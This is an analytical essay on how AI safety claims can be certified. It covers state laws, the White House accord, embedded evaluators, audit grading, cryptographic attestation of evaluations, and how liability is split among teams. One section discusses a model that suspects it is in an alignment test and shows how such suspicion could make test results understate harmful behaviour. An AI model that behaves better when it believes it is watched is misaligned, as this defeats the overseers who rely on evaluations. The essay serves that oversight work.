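Perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state something they know is false, so the perjury clause did not make it a crime merely to fail to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the false claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener replied that honest mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance would not count as perjury.

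Some opponents argued, more persuasively, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. A charge can do a lot of damage even if it fails. Mark Forkner of Boeing, for example, spent five months under indictment before his acquittal. The early version of the bill made this risk unnecessarily worse. An officer can check the record before swearing that a test gave a certain result, but there is no record to check of what an untrained model will be able to do.

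Supporters could answer that the bill dealt with possible mass deaths, and that an executive who deliberately lied about precautions against them deserved to face a criminal charge. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases and that the penalty mostly impresses on people that they must tell the truth. It concluded that removing the clause might not make much difference.

The clause might also have discouraged officers from asking questions, since one who never asked whether test items had leaked would be safer than one who asked and got a worrying answer. The duty to describe one's checks encourages officers to ask, because an officer who had checked nothing would have to admit it in writing. For a statement that depends on the work of four teams, that duty would probably have done more good than the threat of prison.

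Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his message, in which he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed a group of experts, whose report led to a narrower bill.

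### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were.

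New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's SB 53. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
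|---|---|---|---|
| Who must sign | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Nobody named for the framework or the model reports | Nobody named for the framework or the model reports |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Existing law on false documents | Banned, with an exception for good faith | Banned, with an exception for good faith |
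| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York both reduced their original penalties. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts SB 53's earlier maximum at $10 million. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the final maximum as $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

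In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists audits among the proposals that the final law left out.

Both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless misstatement therefore breaks the law, so the standard is close to negligence.

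That suits companies in which different teams hold different facts. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons, but its data team knows that the test questions leaked into the training data. The executive who approved the report might be sincere, but the state could argue that it was unreasonable to publish the result without asking the data team. The state would not have to find one employee who both knew about the leak and made the statement.

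But the ban covers little else. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so the ban would not cover a false figure for rude or fraudulent answers. Assistant A took only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it is not a frontier model under either law, although its training exceeded the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

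### The White House accord

In September 2026 the federal government obtained a promise of outside audits, but without a law behind it. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

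1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

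It originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

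A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord itself has no penalties, but the FTC, whose chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force, might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

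A promise to have an independent audit does not settle who may call themselves an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on auditors' work.

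Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain business if the government adopted these rules. Her criticism is still sound. The accord requires less than European law required of TÜV Rheinland, which was a separate, officially approved company but missed PIP's industrial silicone for years.

Even a good audit under the accord would be limited, because the auditor assesses whether controls work and need not certify any particular test result. A developer could have an excellent procedure for recording evaluations and still quote last month's test result for the current model.

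### Who approves a safety report

Someone at each company must decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set up a group of internal experts to review the evidence and make a recommendation, which the company's leaders could accept or reject. A board committee oversaw the leaders' decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 left approval to an unnamed corporate governance body.

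Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's version came closest to Thompson's idea of naming an overseer in advance. If something went wrong at a company that follows Google DeepMind's approach, an outsider would first have to find out who sat on the body.

The people who approve a release judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they may rely on a summary to do so. Their approval does not certify facts to readers, such as that the tested weights are the ones released. A chief executive who approves a launch usually also benefits from it, which is one reason to want an outsider to examine the evidence.

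### Evaluators inside the developers

Until recently, most outside evaluators received a model shortly before its release and tested it through the same kind of connection that customers use. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had access similar to its employees'. It compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

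Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded assessments, each within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

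With the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, an evaluator could honestly certify much more. An outsider who tests Assistant A over the internet can certify only that certain requests produced certain answers. Someone who can read internal records and talk to the staff could also ask the data team how it searched for leaked items, and check whether the tested weights are the same as those on sale. One person could then compare the work of all four teams, a comparison nobody made effectively for MCAS at Boeing.

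The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be in the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Similarly, an evaluator may be free to refuse OpenAI's requests for delay, but it has a reason to agree because it will need OpenAI's cooperation for its next report.

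A delay can also make an accurate report useless to customers, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time they read it. Redactions are easier to handle if readers know what is missing. When developers redact the documents they publish under SB 53, they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Evaluators' reports would be more convincing if developers followed the same rule when redacting them.

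### Two ways to grade an audit

Readers need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, since both may end in a favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not conduct them.

At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, and have to take much of what the company tells them on trust. This is roughly what the better outside evaluations looked like when the paper appeared. At Level 2, they see more confidential material, look at the organisation as well as its models, and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 add increasing protection against a company trying to deceive its auditors. Level 4 involves continuous verification and is meant to be strong enough to support an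 international treaty.

The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels need technology and methods that are not ready yet.

Suppose the developer of Assistant A quietly starts serving customers a compressed copy of it. A Level 1 auditor, who tests whatever copy the developer supplies, would probably miss the change. A Level 2 auditor might find it by comparing the evaluation record with the deployment team's files. If the developer had falsified those files, only an auditor at a higher level would have much chance of catching it.

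The levels measure how much confidence to place in an audit, and a careful audit can reach an unfavourable conclusion. A company that advertised "Level 2" without publishing the findings would tell its customers very little. The accord does not require any particular level, so a company could satisfy it with the least demanding kind of audit.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) divides an auditor's independence into the three parts in its title. The first is a grade for who controls the auditor. TÜV fell short of the top grade because PIP paid it, and an auditor that a company hires under the accord would also fall short.

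The second part concerns the servers and models used to run the audit. If an outside evaluator runs test T on the developer's own servers, the evaluator depends on the developer to load version 4.1 and not alter the answers. If another of the developer's models scores the answers, that model may overlook the same kinds of harm as Assistant A.

The third part concerns the evidence an evaluator receives, which might be a slide showing "1.2%", the complete evaluation record, or the means to generate new answers. An evaluator given only the slide could do little more than repeat the developer's claim, even if the government appointed and paid them.

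Separate grades are useful because companies can be strong on one part and weak on another, which a single overall grade would hide. METR's staff at Anthropic probably have unusually good evidence, but they work on systems that Anthropic controls. A university researcher who buys an ordinary subscription is much more independent of the company but sees far less.

### Models that suspect a test

Neither scheme solves the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

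The figure implies that the evaluators had few cases in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. Those cases most resemble ordinary use if customers' requests rarely arouse suspicion. The figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, or that the model was hiding anything. It also does not show that the model can tell tests from real work, since a model that wonders about tests all the time would do so with ordinary customers too.

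A calculation for Assistant A shows how much this could matter. Suppose it suspected a test in 96% of test T's requests. If it complies with a share *a* of harmful requests when it is suspicious and a share *b* when it is not, then

0.96*a* + 0.04*b* = 1.2%

If suspicion makes no difference, *a* and *b* are both 1.2%, and the certificate is a fair guide to ordinary use. At the other extreme, the model refuses everything when it is suspicious, so *a* is zero and *b* is 30%. It would then comply with 28.5% of customers' harmful requests if it were suspicious of 5% of them, and with 3% if it were suspicious of 90%. A certificate of "12 of 1,000" could be true in all of these cases.

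The evaluation record can narrow the range. An evaluator could separate the 960 requests that aroused suspicion from the 40 that did not, and count the harmful answers in each group. But 40 is a small sample. Even if the model refused all 40, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests could be as high as about 7%, using the same 95% standard as for Pieces' error rate. The model might also be suspicious without saying so, in which case some of the 40 belong in the other group.

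Evaluators can try to make their tests look more like ordinary work. Those with enough access can also compare how often the model mentions being tested during tests and in real conversations, as far as privacy rules allow. If the rates are similar, the test results are more likely to hold in real use. Until evaluators have made that comparison, they can certify only how the model behaved under stated conditions and how often it appeared to suspect a test.

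## Cryptographically signed records of training and evaluation

Researchers have built systems in which a chip signs a record of the model it ran and the resulting score. This means an evaluator who uses the developer's own servers has to trust the developer less. The record can show which files and programs were used in a test, but not whether the test was any good. Companies that sell access to AI models hardly use these systems yet.

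### Hashes, keys and protected hardware

A hash value is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it identifies the file whatever its name. If one of the billions of numbers in Assistant A's weights changes, so does the hash value. Names are less reliable. In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions, somebody can move a release label to different code, but each hash value belongs to only one version (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*).

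Anybody can compute a file's hash value, so it does not show who approved the file. To show that, a signer needs a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. She signs with the private key, which she keeps secret, and anybody with her public key can check her signatures. If the head of training signs the hash value of version 4.1, anybody with the file, the signature and her public key can confirm that the holder of her private key approved exactly that file.

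She could also sign a false statement that the model scored 99%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that hardware attestation makes this harder by putting the signing key inside a chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can run programs in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a report containing hashes of the software in the enclave. The verifier supplies a fresh random number for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

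The verifier still has to know which program a hash value belongs to. If the programmers publish their source code and it always compiles to the same file, anybody can build the program and compare the hash values.

### How Laminator signs a training run and a score

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, assumed that a model's developer might be dishonest and might control everything on the computer except the enclave. One of their test models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Laminator recorded its training and its accuracy as follows:

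1. The chip hashes the training program, including the code libraries it uses, which gives the program a fixed identity.
2. The program hashes the 37,500 training reviews as it reads them, so nobody can swap the data between hashing and training.
3. It trains the model inside the enclave and hashes the finished weights.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties together the hash values of the weights, the training data, the model's design and the training settings.
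5. Another program loads the weights and 12,500 test reviews into an enclave, hashes both and counts the correct answers. The hardware signs these hash values together with the accuracy, about 86%.

A verifier checks that the signatures trace back to Intel, which made the chip, and that both records contain the same hash of the weights. The verifier also needs a list of the programs that may certify each kind of claim. Without one, a developer could write a program that only prints "99%", and the chip would sign an accurate record that this program had produced that output.

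Training this model took 59 hours, and the hashing and signing added about an eighth of a second. Across all the models, the overhead was at most 0.32% for training and 0.35% for measuring accuracy. These figures compare Laminator with the same work running inside an enclave without it, so they leave out the overhead of the enclave. The largest model also had only about 15 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

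Signing every answer a model gives adds relatively more time. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to answer, and attesting the answer took another 29.67 milliseconds. If the hardware attests to an ordinary key once and the program signs each answer with that key, the added time falls to 0.88 milliseconds. The paper's table lists this overhead as 1.17%, but 0.88 is 117% of 0.75. For a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply, either delay would be trivial.

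### Language models and secret tests

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Laminator, extended the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, running on an Nvidia H100 chip. It produced signed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The overhead was 0.93% to 2.46% when the questions fitted into protected memory. When they stayed on disk, the computer's owner could alter them, so the program had to hash each question as it read it, which raised the overhead to between 7.69% and 11.24%.

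PAL*M can also record that a compressed copy came from a particular set of weights, which would help if Assistant A's deployment team served such a copy. But the record would not show that the copy behaved like the original. PAL*M also does not yet cover training across many machines, which is how companies train their largest models.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are far too slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network. Recording an entire five-hour VGG11 training run with Laminator added 1.2 seconds.

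Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed linking a signed test result to the model that customers use. The enclave serving customers would load only weights whose hash value matched that of the audited weights, and would sign each answer together with the audit result. In their prototype, a small Llama model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (units of text) in an enclave on ordinary processors, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the graphics chip. The researchers expected protected graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

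In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported using an enclave to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts that no model had processed before. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. This deals with leaks differently from the data team's search, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never received.

The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The model used some proprietary code that the evaluators could not inspect, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also developed the model and owned the cloud on which the test ran. An enclave is much more convincing if the developer would have to collude with another company to cheat.

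### The grant-evaluation design

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the model it had announced.

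The agency first signs a manifest, a list of approved hash values, and puts it in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. Before scoring starts, the hardware measures the program's code, the weights, the scoring guide, the prompt template and the security settings. A verifier independent of the agency compares these measurements with the manifest. The enclave then signs a bundle containing the score and the hash values of the original proposal, the cleaned-up text and the model's input and output. If an official later changes a score, the signature no longer matches. A panel of people makes the final decision.

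This is only a proposal, and Bicakci gives no measurements of cost or speed. But the manifest would suit Assistant A because it covers the prompt as well as the weights. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 left the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would not have shown the change. To cover a whole model version, the manifest would also need to list the filters and tools.

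### What a valid signature leaves open

Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was the right computation. If test T's requests are too easy, the hardware will still sign the 1.2% result. Bicakci likewise warns that an agency can apply a biased scoring guide with perfect consistency.

A hash value for the training data shows that the model learned from a particular set of files, but not that these are the "licensed news articles" in the developer's description or that test T is not among them. Laminator leaves those facts to trusted certifiers, so readers again have to take someone's word. Software could close part of this gap, since Laminator can attest anything that a Python program can compute. The data team could run a search for leaked test items inside an enclave and sign the result together with the data hash value that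 appears in the training record. That would prove which edition of test T the team had searched for.

Signed results can also mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and published only the best scorer. Even if hardware had correctly signed all 27 results, readers would have needed a log of every test the developer started, including those with unpublished results.

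A signing key also does not make its holder honest. If Andy Dunks had signed paragraph Q cryptographically, nobody could have forged it, but he would have known no more about Horizon. The hash value that India requires for electronic evidence has the same limit.

The chips are also vulnerable to physical attacks, which Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their security claims. A developer that tests models on its own machines has physical access to the chips. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could produce convincing records of tests that never happened.

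### Who should hold the keys

| Key | Who should hold it | What happens if the holder leaves or the key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's key | The chip itself | The manufacturer withdraws its certificate for that chip |
| Key for one test session | The program in the enclave | The key disappears when the enclave stops |
| Key for the manifest | A body independent of the developer | A successor signs new manifests, and the old ones stay in the log |
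| Employee's key | That employee alone | The company cancels it for new records and keeps the public key to check old ones |

Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest and would prefer a regulator or standards body to do it. An AI developer that maintained its own manifest would have the same conflict, because it could approve a worse model by signing a new manifest. Employees should not share a signing key either, because the signature would not show which of them approved a result.

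After an employee leaves, someone with a copy of their key could sign a record in June and backdate it to March. Bicakci's bundle therefore includes a time stamp from an outside authority. The company should also have departing signers write down what they checked because, as in *Bullcoming*, they may not be available to answer questions later.

### Checking the model that customers get

In 2025, Meta entered a customised Llama 4 on LMArena that differed from the version it released for download. If LMArena had displayed the entry's hash value, anyone could have detected the difference by comparing it with the downloaded file's hash value. LMArena would have had to compute the entry's value itself or get it from protected hardware, since Meta could have supplied the wrong one.

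Customers of an online service have no file to hash, so researchers compare answers instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial services running four Llama models against the weights Meta had released. They sent the same prompts to both and tested whether the answers differed by more than chance. The test can compare answers character by character and needs no access to the service's internal workings (*DiFR*, 2025). Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. On models altered in known ways, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt.

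An honest provider's settings can also cause such differences. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for this by first adjusting for temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and then counting the answers that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to produce. On 26 services that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a provider that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method almost never caught it. A company could easily make that substitution by accident, by failing to update a few servers. The method requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, so outsiders could not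 use it on Assistant A unless the developer released them.

Unofficial resellers are a bigger problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited three of them in depth. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a check that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical test, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

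Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks cannot prove which model a reseller runs or that the reseller intended to deceive. The results still give Assistant A's developer good reason to name the services its certificate covers, because a customer who buys through a reseller may not get the certified model.

Labels from the provider do not help much either. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that are supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even when the name included a fixed release date. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, so the changes may reflect different servers rather than different weights. But a customer could not use the codes to confirm that the tested model was still answering.

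### How far companies use signed records

Record-keeping for ordinary software is well ahead of that for AI models. Package registries tie each version number to a particular file, and programmers keep lists of the exact versions and hash values their programs depend on. An AI developer can sign a file of weights in the same way, but this helps only people who download the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a research system called Atlas, which uses protected hardware to record each step in making a model. According to Duddu and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face can itself measure a developer's model and sign the result, but only for measures it has a method to compute.

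*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed the tools that Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google provide for testing models and found that none of the three companies cryptographically signs the results. The survey relied on company documents from May, and OpenAI planned to close its tool at the end of November.

The companies already have some of the necessary technology. Google and Anthropic sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their services can recognise those parts when a customer's software sends them back. Amazon and Google rent out protected hardware, but Ansari found that neither let customers of its main AI service verify that a model was running on that hardware. He attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology. For secret tests like the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues say the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code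 review.

On the day of a test, a developer can already publish the hash values of the weights, the system prompt and the evaluation record without revealing their contents. If somebody later edits the record or quotes the score for a different model, an auditor with access to the files can detect it.

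## Dividing a certificate and its liability among data, training, evaluation and deployment teams

A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody has altered a test result, but somebody must still be responsible for the certificate's claims. According to the certificate for Assistant A, version 4.1 complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests (1.2%) in test T and is the version now on sale. The data, training, evaluation and deployment teams each know part of this first-hand, so the obvious first step is to ask each for a supporting certificate.

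### Four supporting certificates

A useful supporting certificate contains a statement, a disclaimer and a list of later events that would void it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that each finding of an outside audit should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions end, since a correct finding can become misleading within days.

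| Team | What it states | What it disclaims | What makes it void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "We searched all the training data for this year's edition of test T, by this method, and removed every match" | Rewordings that the method would miss; text that another company used to train a base model | Anyone adds training data, or the evaluators use a different edition |
| Training | "Version 4.1 is the file of weights with this hash value, and we trained it on the data that the data team searched" | How the model behaves; copies that other people compress or fine-tune | Anyone retrains, fine-tunes or compresses the weights |
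| Evaluation | "On 3 May we put the 1,000 requests to the file with this hash value, with these settings, and marked 12 answers as harmful by this rule" | Whether customers make similar requests; whether the items had leaked | Anyone finds an error in the scoring or the record |
| Deployment | "Since 10 May our website has run that file with this system prompt and these filters and tools, and we re-ran test T through a customer's account with this result" | Resellers' services; settings that customers choose | Anyone changes the weights, prompt, filters, tools or routing |

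The evaluation team's statement describes a past event and could stay true for years, but the deployment team might have to renew its statement twice in a week. Reynolds points out that an update reopens only the links it affects, so a new system prompt would require another run of test T but not another search of the training data.

The deployment team has to re-run the test because a list of settings does not show how the product behaves. A quick sample of 100 requests would not be enough, because even if the rate of harmful answers had doubled to 2.4%, the team should expect to see only two or three.

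The four teams may also lack some of the necessary knowledge. Software engineers can count the answers marked as harmful, but it may take a chemist to say whether one of them is a usable recipe. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, require a separate signature from such experts. In their method, the evaluator writes the requirements, a subject expert judges whether the test is relevant, and someone who knows how the organisation uses the system approves the range of acceptable behaviour. All three approve the test plan before anyone runs it, and the subject expert later attests to the judgements on the answers. For test T, this would settle most arguments about what "harmful" means before anyone knew the score.

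### Why someone must sign for the joins

Suppose each of the four statements has a 95% chance of being right, and that the teams' mistakes are independent. The chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so the certificate would be wrong almost one time in five. For a 95% chance overall, each team would have to be right 98.7% of the time. The assumption of independence makes little difference unless the teams tend to be wrong together. If their mistakes never coincided, the chance would be 80%. If they always coincided, it would be 95%.

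This calculation is also too generous, because four true statements can still fail to support the claim if, say, the data team searched for a different edition of the test. Comparing the certificates could reveal that mistake, but it would not reveal another kind that Reynolds describes. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI models. The weaker models' defects are mostly invented citations, which lawyers easily spot, while the best models' defects are mostly omissions of relevant cases, which lawyers often miss. The 90% average then overstates how much the lawyers improve the best models' drafts, even though every description in the certificates matches.

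Something similar could happen to Assistant A. Suppose the evaluators tested the model without its filter, and another team certifies that the filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, averaged over several models. Multiplying the figures gives an estimate of 1.2 harmful answers reaching customers per 1,000 harmful requests. But Assistant A already refuses crude requests, so the twelve harmful answers it does give may be hard to recognise as harmful. If the filter catches only four of them, customers receive eight per 1,000, nearly seven times the estimate.

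The best way to find this out is to test the finished product, including its filter. Whoever certifies that the parts work together therefore needs the authority to order tests, in addition to comparing documents. There are few proven methods to follow. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

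### One signer for everything: the engineer's seal

The simplest arrangement is for one senior person to sign for the whole certificate. Missouri law in 1978 set such a rule for engineers. A licensed engineer who put a personal seal on plans was responsible for the "whole" engineering project, unless the engineer attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents.

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm, had sealed the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project. The Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes what went wrong.

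In the original design, steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways and supported each of them separately. Havens, the company that made the steel parts, asked to use two sets of rods instead, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Duncan approved the change and assured the architect that it was safe, without making the necessary calculations. Federal investigators found that the connections in the original design had 60% of the strength the building code required, and that the change reduced this to 31%.

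Nobody had properly designed these connections. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design them. Havens thought the engineers already had, which the court considered a reasonable reading of their drawings. Because each firm relied on the other for the design, a certificate from each about its own work might not have revealed the fault.

Gillum denied that his seal covered the drawings Havens made, testifying that "without authority and ability to direct them" he could not accept responsibility for another company's employees. An AI developer might well say the same about a base model it bought. But Gillum had not disclaimed the drawings, and his firm had agreed to provide all the structural engineering. The court also held that the custom of leaving connections to the fabricator could not override the statute. It upheld the state board's decision to revoke both men's licences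 and the firm's certificate.

The seal therefore worked well after the disaster. The board did not have to identify the mistake that caused the collapse, because it could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had not fallen. An AI regulator with a similar rule could stop someone from signing certificates before a false certificate hurt anyone.

The seal did much less to prevent the disaster. Gillum had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. After the lobby's roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to recheck the whole structure, and Gillum promised that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel." The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof. One disaster cannot show how often the seal makes engineers careful, because cases where their care prevented a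 collapse don't lead to hearings. It does show that a signer may fail to check the work even when he is fully responsible for it, has been asked about it directly and his firm is paid extra to check it.

Missouri later narrowed the rule. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes engineers responsible for the documents they seal, not for the whole project. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bird v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors* (2008) concerned an engineer who had sealed plans drafted largely by an architect. Under that decision, an engineer may review, modify and seal other people's plans, even if he did not supervise the work, as long as he takes full responsibility for them. One expert can realistically do this for a set of building plans, but nobody can read all of Assistant A's training data.

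### When each team signs only for its own part

Under the opposite arrangement, each team certifies only what it can honestly state, and nobody has to vouch for the rest. This would suit many AI engineers. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought that someone else, almost always at another point in the chain, should deal with it.

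One of them compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customers' pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he had not built it. He also left responsibility for biased translations to the client who would deploy the system. The researchers thought he was stating what he saw as facts, not making excuses.

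Several had trouble with the forms their employers used to check for such problems. One engineer was given a privacy questionnaire with questions about the security of stored data, which only the IT staff understood. Another felt that answering questions about the wider product meant making statements beyond his authority. At a different company, software engineers often completed the form, although a colleague who talked to customers thought his own answers might have been more useful. Supporting certificates would help because each team would answer only the questions it understands.

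The interviews covered harm in general rather than test scores. The researchers also found some participants through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. But other work describes the same pattern. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls it a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company in a supply chain can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on AI accountability, finds that responsibility can become just as diluted among the teams and managers of a single organisation.

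A buyer of Assistant A who received only the four supporting certificates would struggle to hold any team liable if the filter missed most of the model's harmful answers. Every team could point to a true statement and an accurate disclaimer.

### Scoped certificates under one accountable signer

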